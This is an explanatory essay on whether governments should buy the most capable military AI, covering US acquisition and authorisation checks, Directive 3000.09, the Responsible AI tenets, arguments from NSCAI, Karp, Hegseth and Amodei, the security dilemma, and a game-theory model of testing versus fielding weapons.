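# Should governments buy the most capable military technology, and what happens to the checks on its use?

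## Who decides what armed forces buy, and who can stop them

Military AI is machine learning software used by armed forces. Such software derives its rules from data instead of getting them from a programmer. The term covers office chatbots, programs that pick out tanks in satellite images, and weapons that find their own targets. Many governments hold that their forces should have the most capable version available. Whether that is wise depends partly on the technology and partly on who can refuse it.

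Suppose a supplier offers a defence ministry a new drone. The army's current drones need a pilot to choose each target, but this one can search a stretch of road, recognise military vehicles and strike them by itself, even when the enemy has jammed the radio link. Someone must decide whether to buy the drone and whether to send it to units, and a commander must later decide whether to launch it. Different people usually make these decisions, and an official who can block the purchase may have no say over the launch.

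A check is a person or body able to delay, refuse, expose or punish a use of military power.

### From requirement to investigation

In the United States, the Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the administration has called the Department of War since September 2025) would take the drone through about seven stages, though real programmes skip some and repeat others.

A purchase starts with a requirement, in which officers write down what they need the drone to do. A service that sees no need can decline to write one. In 2021 a panel of senior officers, the Joint Requirements Oversight Council, also approved the performance requirements for joint systems. Stopping a purchase takes the least effort at this stage, but the stage is easy to overlook. If the document already requires a drone that can strike with its radio link cut, everyone involved later will argue about how to make autonomy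 work, because someone has already decided that the army wants it.

At the contract stage, a contracting officer can decline to sign, Congress can withhold the money, and the supplier can refuse the terms. In early 2026, Anthropic, an American AI developer, rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against the use of its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon responded with coercive measures, according to Liang's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The number of contracts makes this stage hard to monitor. Federal agencies reportedly more than doubled their use of AI from 2023 to 2024, according to *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress.

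Testers then run trials, known as test and evaluation, to establish whether a system works, and how it fails, under realistic conditions. They can report that the drone mistakes ambulances for army trucks, but they generally cannot cancel it. A more senior official has to read the report and act on it.

Most of the formal vetoes come at the authorisation stage. Lawyers review whether the state can use the new weapon lawfully. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires parties to the protocol to conduct these legal weapons reviews; the United States is not a party and conducts them under its own policy. Safety officials review the weapon's hazards. Because this drone picks its own targets, a group of very senior officials must also approve it under Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons.

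Fielding, the delivery of the drone to the units that will fly it, needs more permissions: to connect to military networks, for instance, or to transmit on a given frequency. Each permission has an owner, and each owner can hold things up. A memo that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026 gives a rare list of these hold-ups for one class of equipment, the systems that shoot down or jam enemy drones. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, it covers network permissions, radio spectrum, weapons safety and legal review, and it puts limits on all of them. Lawyers should finish within 10 days of receiving the information they need. A service may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. An official who rejects a request must sign an explanation, which goes to a joint task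 force, and if an approver stays silent for 30 days the requester must alert the secretary's front office. (Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reported a new version in November, so some of these details may have moved.)

There is a good case for deadlines like these. Defences against drones have to arrive before an attack, and a passive sensor doesn't need as much scrutiny as a missile. But the memo also makes it harder to refuse a system. According to ExecutiveGov's summary, an official who rejects a system must give a signed explanation. The summary mentions no such requirement for an official who approves one.

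Once the drone is in use, the decision passes to the commander who orders the launch and the operator who carries it out. Either can hold back, and a military lawyer can advise them to. If the drone kills the wrong people, the last stage is an investigation by the military, an inspector general, Congress or, less often, a court. The Pentagon announced an investigation after a strike on an elementary school in the Iranian city of Minab killed an estimated 120 children, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report from June 2026. The school was labeled a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. Accountability in practice means being able to establish who decided something and make them answer for it, so an investigator in such a case has to find out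 who entered the label, who should have corrected it and who approved the target.

### Three kinds of system

The drone is an autonomous weapon system, meaning that once activated it can select and engage targets without further human action. A decision-support system recommends targets or actions and leaves the formal decision to a person. One example is the Pentagon's Maven, begun in 2017. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report, describes Maven as detecting and identifying objects in imagery and video and directing analysts to unusual activity in near real time. A general-purpose model is a large AI model, usually commercial, that can be used for many tasks it wasn't specifically built for. Familiar examples are Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT.

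General-purpose models are hard to write rules for because the rule that fits depends on what someone asks the model to do on a given day. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, said such tools could draft a report to Congress in five hours instead of 200 hours of staff time, according to Fortune (2026). NOTUS reports that models of the same general kind can help troops identify likely targets, as in the war in Iran. A rule written for office software would have no reason to cover civilian casualties, and weapons rules do not apply to a chatbot.

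Directive 3000.09 has this problem because it governs only weapon systems and leaves out unarmed platforms. Software like Maven therefore seems to be exempt from its senior review, even when forces fire a missile within minutes of the software's recommendation. The directive also leaves out cyber tools. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official then in charge of the policy, told DefenseScoop (2023) that other policies already governed those tools and that the department saw no need to add them. That may be right for cyber tools, but a reader who finds no obstacle in the directive still knows little about which other rules apply.

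Checks designed for software can also leave gaps. A rule that a person must approve every recommendation does not cover the drone, because the drone makes no recommendations. A supplier's conditions may restrict a rented commercial model but not software that the ministry wrote itself.

The categories are also unstable. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that no one can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. NDTV reports that in April 2026 the Pentagon approved, but did not publish, a revised targeting doctrine that describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". In such systems, a recommendation goes ahead unless somebody stops it, which makes a decision-support system very close to an autonomous weapon. The Pentagon responded to the report by saying that a human is always "in the loop" for critical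 operational decisions, meaning that a person has to act before the machine does.

### When a check acts, and whether it can

Requirements officers, testers, lawyers and the legislators who approve funding act before a system is used, when they can still undo a mistake. Operators and commanders act during use, with only minutes or seconds to decide. Investigators and courts act afterwards and cannot undo a strike, but the prospect of an investigation can make a commander more careful, provided someone keeps the records investigators would need. Oversight lag, the time between fielding a system and being able to examine it effectively, affects all of them. If the supplier replaces the software every few weeks, they may be examining a version that is no longer in use.

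For each of the main checks, the table compares legal authority with the practical ability to use it.

| Check | When it acts | Formal power | What it needs in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers and legal reviewers | Before use | Report failure, or find the weapon unlawful | Staff, time, access to the version that units will use |
| Person approving a strike | During use | Reject the recommendation | Time, and information from outside the system |
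| Soldier or official | Before or during use | Refuse an unlawful order | Enough knowledge to see that it is unlawful |
| Legislature | Before and after use | Withhold money, change the law, demand reports | Early notice and technical staff |
| Supplier | Mostly before use | Decline the contract or set terms | Other customers, or some technical hold on the system |
| Court | Mostly after use | Halt a policy, award damages, convict | Someone entitled to sue or prosecute, and evidence |

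An oversight body can keep its authority but lose the capacity to use it. Liang notes that a Senate bill would give more duties to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the Pentagon's senior tester, in the same year that the department's budget request cut the office's funding by two-thirds. A company with no legal authority or place in the chain of command can also hold a practical veto, because it may be able to switch off an AI model that it runs on its own servers. In June 2026 President Donald Trump moved to end that veto through the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which orders agencies to ensure, by contract or other means, that no commercial entity can disable or degrade an AI system on which troops depend.

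The secretary can exercise some practical power before Congress legislates. In September 2026 Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters. Only Congress can authorise a new unified combatant command. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, obtained a memo of 30 November in which the two men running the project set October 2027 as the date for initial operations. They wrote that if legislation does not arrive, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary." Days later Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported that backing in Congress was weak. It is unclear how much of a command Hegseth could assemble by delegation, but he could probably assemble some of it,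 since Williams (2026), in *Under new management*, reported that in July he had created a direct-reporting manager for unmanned systems by memo alone.

### Directive 3000.09

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the current public text, took effect on 25 January 2023 and replaced a version from November 2012. Its main requirement is that designers build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force."

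The requirement depends heavily on what "appropriate" means. According to a US government paper from 2018, no single level of human judgment fits every weapon and situation, and the judgment may concern how, when, where and why to employ the weapon, so nobody has to approve each shot. A department official blurred this point in June 2026 by telling NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". But the directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and engages targets without further intervention by an operator, and it sets out a procedure for approving such weapons, which the drone in the example could pass.

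To pass, the weapon would need to perform as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. It would have to finish its attacks within the time and area its commander intended. If it could not, it would have to break off or ask the operator for further input. If the way it operates changes, for instance through new machine learning, it must be tested again.

The drone would need two rounds of senior approval on top of the ordinary weapons review. Three officials must approve it before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the under secretary for research and engineering. In the second round, before fielding, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the under secretary for research and engineering. Any one of the three can block the drone in either round. The deputy secretary of defense can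 waive the review in cases of "urgent military need", which a department on a wartime footing could interpret very broadly.

It is hard to establish how often anyone has gone through this procedure. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Breaking Defense in 2023 that the 2012 version required a review without explaining how to carry one out, and that the new version explained how. When DefenseScoop (2023) asked about particular weapons later that year, a spokesperson declined to discuss the review of any of them.

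The directive is executive policy, not statute. A deputy secretary approved it, and the department's leaders can rewrite it. Congress requires the secretary to notify the defence committees of any change within 30 days and give reasons, to report each year until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and to tell Congress about waivers. None of these requirements lets Congress stop a change.

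In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee tried to go further. Its draft of the annual defence policy bill would write the review process into law and require supervision by human operators, a means of terminating an attack, and records of how the system selected its targets. The House committee's draft would require the Pentagon to update the directive but leave it more discretion, and Liang thought it uncertain whether the Senate language would become law. Horowitz, who led the last rewrite of the directive, told NOTUS that he was not especially worried about another, because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons, but that it would be useful for Congress to put a requirement for human judgment into law. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, warned in the same article that any policy on this technology would be out of date in six months. That is a fair objection to writing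 test procedures into statute, but a much weaker one to simply requiring that a person be responsible for the decision to use force, because that requirement does not depend on the state of the software.

In a White House memorandum of 5 June 2026, Trump gave the secretary 90 days to update the directive, which put the deadline in early September, and ordered a review every year after that. No public report of a new version seems to have appeared by early December. This is weak evidence that none exists, because the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April without telling the public, though the secretary would still have to notify Congress of a new version. The 2023 text is the best available guide to the rules, though it may have been replaced.

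### The six Responsible AI tenets

"Responsible AI" is the Pentagon's name for its approach to making AI systems safe and trustworthy. It began with five ethical principles in February 2020, under which AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. In May 2021 the deputy secretary sent senior leaders a memorandum, cited here as Department of Defense (2021), with six tenets for putting the principles into effect:

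1. **Responsible AI governance:** set up disciplined structures for oversight and accountability, in each component and across the department, with clear guidelines and incentives.
2. **Warfighter trust:** provide training, and a framework for testing that includes real-time monitoring, measures of the algorithm's confidence and feedback from users.
3. **AI product and acquisition lifecycle:** develop tools, policies and guidance that carry Responsible AI through the whole acquisition process by way of systems engineering and risk management.
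4. **Requirements validation:** build Responsible AI into all applicable requirements, including the joint ones.
5. **Responsible AI ecosystem:** work with universities, industry, other government bodies and allies, and promote global norms based on shared values.
6. **AI workforce:** build, train, equip and retain staff who are able to do all this.

These are instructions to build an organisation, and none of them identifies a person who may refuse a system that falls short. Alissa Czyz, who directed GAO's review of the subject, told the radio station KJZZ that "it's not a department instruction", only something the department has signalled that its people should implement (KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026)). Subordinates have reason to follow a deputy secretary's memo, but it is not a law that an outsider could enforce in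 court.

For weapons, the tenets have somewhat firmer backing. The Department of Defense's summary of Directive 3000.09 includes a requirement that systems with AI be consistent with the ethical principles and with the 2022 Responsible AI strategy, which spelled out the tenets in 64 lines of effort. Decision-support systems outside the directive lack this backing. The department's leaders can also change what "Responsible AI" covers by memorandum. According to GAO, Hegseth's AI strategy memorandum of January 2026 clarified that the phrase means using models free from usage policies that may limit lawful military applications.

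## The argument for buying the most capable technology

The argument that armed forces should have the most capable AI available has six premises:

1. Rivals will adopt military AI whatever one's own government does.
2. Superior capability deters enemies, or beats them if they attack anyway.
3. Delay costs more than error.
4. A state owes its soldiers the best protection it can provide.
5. Precise weapons can spare civilians.
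6. Elected governments, rather than companies or autocrats, should hold this power.

Supporters conclude from these premises that a government should buy the best AI it can get. Many also conclude that its forces should start using that AI at once and with few restrictions, which is a separate claim and harder to defend.

The best-known statements of the case are American. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), a bipartisan group of 15 technologists, executives, academics and security officials, made the case in a 2021 report to Congress and the president. Alexander Karp, who runs the software company Palantir, and his colleague Nicholas Zamiska made it again in *The Technological Republic* (2025). Hegseth adopted it as policy in his AI strategy memorandum of 9 January 2026 (Department of War, 2026). The department issued two related memoranda the same day, and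 Hegseth gave a speech on 12 January, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, defends a more limited version. Karp and Amodei both run companies that have sold to the Pentagon, so they stand to gain if governments accept the argument. But Amodei has turned down Pentagon terms that he thought went too far.

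### What rivals are doing

Karp and Zamiska wrote that adversaries will develop software for the battlefield "whether or not we do". If they are right, a country that abstains from building such weapons only changes who has them. *The Technological Republic in Brief*, Palantir's 22-point summary of their book, states that the remaining question is who will build AI weapons and for what purpose.

Fortune (2026) read this as a reply to tech workers who object to military contracts, and it has some force against them. After employees protested in 2018, Google declined to renew its contract for Maven, but Palantir took over the work and the project continued. A government that holds back is in a different position from Google, though, because rival governments watch what it does and may adjust their own plans.

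Much of the public evidence on China comes from the Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), an annual report to Congress. According to DefenseScoop (2025), the report describes Chinese investment during 2024 in AI for unmanned systems, intelligence analysis, decision-making, cyber operations and information campaigns. Chinese planners expect the next revolution in military affairs to come when armed forces fully integrate AI, big data and advanced computing, according to a passage quoted in California Insider's *5 Key Findings From the Pentagon Report on China's Military*. Deseret News (2026) highlighted the report's findings that China's announced defence budget has nearly doubled since Xi Jinping's first full year as party leader and that China expects to be able to fight and win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027.

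These findings cover money, doctrine and intentions, but not how many AI systems Chinese units use from day to day, how well those systems work or how much testing they get. The Pentagon also has a reason to describe China as formidable, since Congress reads the report and sets the Pentagon's budget. Erickson (2025), in *Department of War Just Released 2025 China Military Power Report*, pointed out that the same report records widespread removals of Chinese generals and admirals, some of them previously unknown. Repeatedly replacing senior officers might make it harder for an army to reorganise around a new technology, or it might lead to the promotion of people who are keener on it, but outsiders don't seem to know which.

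Ferguson (2026) writes in *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race* that by 2024 the war in Ukraine had made clear that drones would dominate future wars and that the West depended on a drone industry dominated by China. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei ranks China second to the United States in the most advanced AI and puts it several years behind in making frontier chips in quantity. Hegseth, in his memorandum, tells the department to "build on its lead" over adversaries in integrating AI. These claims are compatible, because China may be well ahead in making drones and behind in making the chips that train the best models.

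According to NSCAI's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Risks Associated with AI-Enabled Warfare*, a chapter of its 2021 report, Russia has a record of deploying under-tested weapons and sent poorly performing unmanned ground vehicles into combat in Syria.

Rivals are adopting military AI, so the first premise holds in that sense. The case for haste depends on the stronger claim that rivals will soon field systems good enough to beat a state that spent longer on testing. There is little public evidence for that claim, and the vehicles in Syria are slight evidence against it.

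### Deterrence and the cost of delay

Deterrence works by persuading an enemy that it would lose more from an attack than it gained. Karp and Zamiska credit American military supremacy, and not only the atomic bomb, with helping to prevent a war between great powers since 1945. They expect AI to decide future wars and want software to become the deterrent of this century. They find the Pentagon's 2024 request of $1.8 billion for AI absurdly low, at about 0.2% of a proposed budget of $886 billion. In a second excerpt from the book, in Semafor, they cite the economist Thomas Schelling, who wrote in the 1960s that the power to hurt is bargaining power.

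Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that a nation with powerful AI facing one that is three years behind could resemble Second World War Marines facing medieval swordsmen. By powerful AI he means something like a country of geniuses in a datacenter, which he thinks is likely if current trends continue for another year or two. Because the comparison is about that future technology, it is little evidence about the value of the targeting software on sale now.

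Software also poses a problem as a deterrent, because an enemy has to know about a weapon to fear it. Everyone knew what the atomic bomb could do after Hiroshima, but a state that demonstrates its targeting software in detail also shows the enemy how to fool it. If deterrence fails, winning the war depends on much besides superior technology.

The premise about delay comes from a serious problem, which is how to decide before the facts are known. Eric Schmidt, who had run Google, and Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, raised it in *Letter from the Chair and Vice Chair*, which opens the NSCAI report. They borrowed Henry Kissinger's point that leaders have the most freedom to act when they know least, and have often lost that freedom by the time they know enough. NSCAI's *Final Report Executive Summary* therefore urged the country to "act now to field AI systems", and the commission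 wanted the Pentagon ready for AI by 2025. Waiting can also kill people, since a base without a working defence against drones may lose soldiers during every month that officials spend reviewing one.

Hegseth went further in the Department of War memorandum, writing that "speed wins" and that the department must accept that moving too slowly is riskier than "imperfect alignment." He didn't define alignment, which AI researchers use to mean getting a system to do what people intend and officials often use to mean agreement between offices. Whichever he meant, he estimated neither risk, so he was telling officials to accept the comparison without showing them that it was true.

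The memorandum's instructions follow from that comparison. A Pentagon office must rank AI projects by speed and impact and report on them every month. A system's future funding will depend largely on how much it is used and how it affects missions. Military exercises that don't meaningfully include AI face a budget review. Officials must treat risk trade-offs "as if we were at war", and vendors must deliver their newest models within 30 days of release. A Barrier Removal Board can waive requirements that are not in statute. Emil Michael, the official in charge of much of this, said "Speed defines victory in the AI era", according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*.

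One argument for fielding technology quickly is that early use is a form of testing, and probably the most realistic one. Hegseth wants to give operators software, collect their reactions within days, and send out improvements before the enemy can adapt. No laboratory can fully predict how an enemy will jam or deceive a drone, and Ferguson also considers real-time feedback from combat units essential to drone warfare.

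But somebody has to notice the failures and have the power to act on them. In *The Pentagon’s AI Surge is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy*, Janet Abou-Elias and William Hartung of the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours military restraint, complained that the Pentagon would now measure success by the rate of adoption instead of reliability. That is slightly unfair, because Hegseth also ordered measures of mission impact, but the public text of his order doesn't require anyone to count errors.

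The bigger problem is that Hegseth applied one comparison of risks to very different systems. His seven priority projects include chatbots for three million personnel and software agents for everything "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. A mistake in a draft supply report wastes an hour, while a mistake in a target list can kill a family. Delay could easily be the greater risk for supply reports and the smaller one for target lists.

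### Soldiers, civilians and elected governments

The premise with the widest appeal may be that the state has a duty to equip the soldiers it sends into danger, who cannot buy their own air defences. Schmidt and Work wanted people in national security to have "the best technology in the world" to defend themselves as well as the country. *The Technological Republic in Brief* argues that if a Marine asks for a better rifle, the country should build it, and that the same applies to software.

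The comparison to a rifle is a good one, but it supports testing at least as much as speed. A Marine who asks for a better rifle wants one that fires when wet and doesn't jam, and an armourer who handed over an untested model would have failed in their duty. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) gave the same duty as a reason for keeping Anthropic's models out of fully autonomous weapons, saying the company would not knowingly endanger "America's warfighters and civilians".

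One study of the war in Afghanistan, which NSCAI cited, attributed about half of the incidents in which US forces caused civilian casualties to misidentified targets. Software that recognises targets more accurately than a tired analyst could prevent some of those casualties, and its records would let investigators reconstruct what happened. The commission added that if the law required a person to approve every step of an attack, commanders might turn to unguided weapons that need fewer approvals and do more damage.

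Even a reader who distrusts the military has reason to take this argument seriously. In its 2019 interim findings, the commission said that AI could reduce both civilian casualties and the danger to American troops (Breaking Defense, 2019). But the benefit depends on how often commanders use the improved weapon. Suppose that 10 of every 100 strikes hit the wrong target and new software halves that rate. If the commander keeps ordering 100 strikes, the number of mistaken strikes falls to five. But if the software makes it practical to order 300, the number rises to 15, and more civilians may die although each strike is safer.

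Accurate recognition also can't correct a false entry in a database. At the school in Minab, where outdated data reportedly led to a military label, a more precise missile would only have been more likely to hit the school. In a further objection to the commission's account, Just Security argued that the user of an autonomous weapon doesn't choose a specific target, so the weapon is inherently unpredictable for the people around it. Audits have also not always supported past claims of precision. Abou-Elias and Hartung cite GAO on the 1991 Gulf War. The Pentagon and its contractors claimed that one laser-guided bomb could destroy one target, but the coalition dropped an average of 11 tons of guided and 44 tons of unguided munitions for each target it destroyed.

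In 2021 the commission made its claim only for weapons that were "properly designed and tested". It expected American weapons to meet that condition because it trusted the Pentagon's existing procedures, including legal review and the senior approvals in Directive 3000.09. In a 2026 memorandum, Hegseth listed "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas in which officials must eliminate "blockers". Anyone persuaded by the commission's argument therefore has a reason to object to the memorandum.

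The last premise compares democracies with autocracies, and governments with companies. On the first comparison, Schmidt and Work called the competition with China a competition of values and pointed to China's use of AI for repression. On the second, voters can remove a president but not the head of a software company. Hegseth ordered the use of models free of suppliers' limits on lawful military use, with an "any lawful use" clause in contracts. This shifts power from companies to the government, though he presented it as "Hard-Nosed Realism" and didn't mention voters. Amodei accepts the principle up to a point, agreeing in his February statement that the Pentagon, "not private companies, makes military decisions".

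Amodei's reservation is that AI could make it easier for an elected government to use force against its own citizens. Democracies have so far found it hard to turn an army on their citizens, partly because many people would have to cooperate. AI tools need few operators, so he fears "too small a number of 'fingers on the button'". He compares armed democracies to an immune system, which protects the body but can also attack it. He would have them use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic enemies. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* he proposed that judges or a legal panel should be able to switch off autonomous weapons, and that no government should use them at home.

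Elected governments deserve control of the most capable military technology more than companies do because they answer to voters, legislatures and courts. This argument gets a little weaker each time one of those bodies loses the ability to see or stop what the armed forces are doing.

### Why a defensive purchase looks threatening

Suppose one state buys thousands of autonomous drones to defend itself against invasion. The neighbouring state's planners cannot be sure the drones are only for defence, and the drones could also attack their ports, so they buy drones too. The first state takes this as proof that it was right to worry and orders more. Scholars of international relations call this a security dilemma. What one state does to make itself safer makes another less safe, and the response can leave both worse off, even if neither wanted a fight.

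Software probably makes the dilemma worse. Satellite images can show how many missile silos a state has, but not whether its drones choose their own targets. NSCAI concluded that states had no feasible way to prove to one another how their drones choose targets, because inspectors would need access to the code and no state would grant it. That was one of its reasons for opposing a treaty ban on autonomous weapons. Without such proof, cautious planners on each side will assume the worst about the other.

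A state deters a nuclear attack by being able to strike back after one. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani discuss the fear that advanced AI could locate all of an adversary's nuclear weapons and so allow a first strike to destroy them. A navy might buy such a system to protect its ships from submarines, but the state that owns the submarines would see a threat to its only means of retaliation.

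Some evidence suggests that the pace of China's military buildup depends on how it perceives the United States. When the Pentagon reported that Chinese production of nuclear weapons had slowed, Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that Beijing might see less of an existential threat than it did around 2021 and so feel less urgency. But he also mentioned an overhaul of the missile forces after a corruption scandal, which could explain the slowdown even if China's fears have not changed. This is one analyst's interpretation and concerns only warheads, and there seems to be no equally specific evidence for AI.

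American statements have probably not helped. In December 2025 the Pentagon told Congress that it did not seek to "strangle, dominate or humiliate China" and wanted only to prevent any country in the Indo-Pacific from dominating the United States or its allies (quoted in South China Morning Post, *Pentagon says Chinese aircraft carriers, 6th-generation fighters make US ‘vulnerable’*, 2025). Seventeen days later Hegseth signed a memorandum titled "Accelerating America's Military AI Dominance". A planner in Beijing unsure which document to believe would find it safer to plan for the second.

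Karp and Zamiska argue that if adversaries will proceed regardless, an American purchase provokes nothing new, and holding back would only help them. China may build AI weapons whatever the United States does, but American purchases could still affect how fast China builds them and how much human control it keeps. The Center for AI Policy's *Report on Autonomous Weapons and AI Policy* applies the same logic to the United States, predicting that Americans will probably reduce human involvement to avoid a tactical disadvantage, since rivals are unlikely to insist on it. If planners in both countries reason this way, each side will loosen its checks because it expects the other to.

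### A game with two states

A simple game shows when that reasoning holds. States A and B have each bought a new AI weapon. Each must choose whether to test it first or field it at once, without knowing the other's choice. Each cell lists A's payoff first and B's second, and higher is better.

| | B tests first | B fields at once |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests first** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A fields at once** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

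If both sides test, both get reliable weapons and a calmer rivalry, worth 3 to each. If only one fields, it gains an advantage worth 4 and the other gets 0. If both field, the advantages cancel out and both have unreliable weapons, worth 1 to each.

If B tests, A gets 3 by testing and 4 by fielding. If B fields, A gets 0 by testing and 1 by fielding. Whatever B does, A gets one more point by fielding, so fielding dominates testing. The same is true for B, so both field and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had tested. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to test doesn't help, because each side gains by breaking it.

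The result depends on the payoff of 4 for fielding while the rival tests. Suppose that payoff is only 2, because untested systems often lose their targets or shoot at the wrong ones. If B tests, A now gets 3 by testing and 2 by fielding, so A should test too. Mutual testing is now stable, because neither side gains by switching to fielding. Mutual fielding is also stable, because a state whose rival fields still gets 0 by testing and 1 by fielding.

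The outcome now depends on what the states expect of each other. Let *p* be the probability A assigns to B testing. Testing gives A an average of 3*p*, and fielding gives 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Testing is better when 3*p* > 1 + *p*, which is when *p* is above one half. In the original game, fielding gave 4*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, so it was better than testing however much A trusted B.

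The commission described the nuclear version of this problem as a "classic prisoner's dilemma", but its remedy fits the second game, in which each side would rather be careful as long as the other is. The commission hoped that countries would have less incentive to build risky launch systems if they were confident that others were not building them. In a true prisoner's dilemma, that confidence would not change either side's choice.

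Which game real states are playing depends largely on how often untested systems fail and how much harm a failure does. Suppose a state that fields an untested system alone gets 4 when it works and 0 when it fails. A value of 2 then describes a system that works half the time, and testing remains the better reply to a rival that tests unless the system works more than three-quarters of the time. Hegseth wrote that in his priority projects "failure accelerates learning and improvement", which implies that failures do little harm. If a failure still left the state with 2, fielding would be the better choice once the system worked more than half the time. Such mild failures are plausible for an office chatbot but much less so for a weapon on sentry duty. *The Case for Caution* (Plummer, 2025) describes a trial in which Marines hid in a cardboard box and advanced on an autonomous system whose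 sensors never detected them.

Failures would also improve the position of the state that tests. If B's untested drones malfunction, A is not helpless while it finishes its trials, so a payoff of 0 is too low. If that payoff is 2 instead, and fielding alone is still worth 2, testing becomes A's best choice whatever B does. A state with a comfortable lead, or with older weapons that still work, is closer to this position. Hegseth's claim of an American lead therefore weakens his case for hurrying, unless rivals are catching up very quickly.

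The risk of testing a weapon before fielding it also depends on how long the test takes and how long the advantage lasts. A three-week test uses up little of a two-year advantage, but a weapon tested for two years will be obsolete if the enemy changes its jamming every month. Amodei worries that each generation of AI could help to design the next, putting the leader permanently ahead. Even a short delay in developing AI would then be very damaging, but a country could stay ahead in its laboratories without giving its soldiers untested weapons.

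The commission noted that Russia and China keep their testing procedures secret, if they have any, which keeps Washington's *p* low. The United States publishes Directive 3000.09, which gives a rival some reason to think that Americans test, but a public order to remove obstacles to fielding gives the rival reason to doubt it. The commission recommended talks with both countries, partly to explain the danger of unsafe systems, and suggested an agreement on autonomous weapons modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. Such talks can't show either side the other's code, but they might raise *p* slightly, which can be enough in the second game.

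The table includes payoffs only for states, not for the people their weapons might harm. An untested weapon that kills villagers in a third country lowers neither state's payoff unless its government chooses to count those deaths. Counting them would lower the value of fielding a weapon early.

### Owning a weapon and using it freely

In the game, states choose between the two options after they have already bought the weapon. Someone who thinks fielding it at once is reckless can still accept that the state should own it, and most of the six premises are about ownership. For example, if rivals will have autonomous drones, a state needs some of its own, if only to learn how to defeat them. Elected governments also have to acquire the technology if they are the ones who should hold this power. Neither premise establishes how soon a general should send the drones out, or over which towns.

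Amodei made this distinction in his February statement. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" but that today's leading AI systems were not reliable enough to power them, and he offered to work with the Pentagon to make the systems more reliable. He said the Pentagon did not accept the offer. The commission separated the two questions differently, by seeking both to field AI widely and to keep rigorous testing.

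The premise about delay would link the case for buying the technology to the case for loosening checks on it, because it concerns use rather than ownership. The premise is strongest for a country under attack. Ukraine can count the positions and soldiers it loses by waiting, and combat with the Russian army tests Ukraine's drones every day. Hegseth told officials to weigh risks "as if we were at war," which means assuming that delay would cause similar losses in every AI project in the department, including those that face no current enemy.

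His supporters could fairly reply that merely owning a weapon is worth very little. No one learns anything from a weapon that stays in a warehouse, and each safeguard can become another reason never to issue it. Schmidt and Work reported that the business leaders on the commission were exasperated by how slowly the government moved, because they knew large institutions could adopt AI. NSCAI's *AI and Warfare* adds that even a military with the right technology will be at a disadvantage without the concepts and operations to use it. A military develops this ability to absorb technology, called adoption capacity, only through practice.

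But soldiers can practise with AI without being free to use it in combat. Morgan Plummer, a former Army officer and defence official who now works for an advocacy group, wants the Pentagon to use AI aggressively where it is ready, as in logistics and data analysis, and to move deliberately elsewhere. Plummer wants units to experiment more in the field, but would bar any AI system from the kill chain until an independent team has tried to break it. Congress has leaned the same way. *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, from the Institute for National Strategic Studies, reports that both chambers' drafts of the defence policy bill for fiscal 2026 told the secretary to integrate commercial AI and develop frameworks for governing it.

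Governments can also change limits on use faster than they can train soldiers. If war breaks out, a minister can lift a restriction on a drone in an afternoon, but a unit that has never flown it will need months to learn. Soldiers can practise with the drone every week on a range while the rule against launching it over a town stays in force.

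## When the most capable system is not the most effective

A weapon can be better than its rivals in some ways and worse in others, which complicates the case for buying the best military AI. That case assumes that better technology produces better military results. The system with the highest peak performance in good conditions may be less reliable in bad ones. If it costs more, an army can buy fewer and can lose fewer before it runs short. If it is hard to use, a tired 20-year-old soldier may not get that performance out of it.

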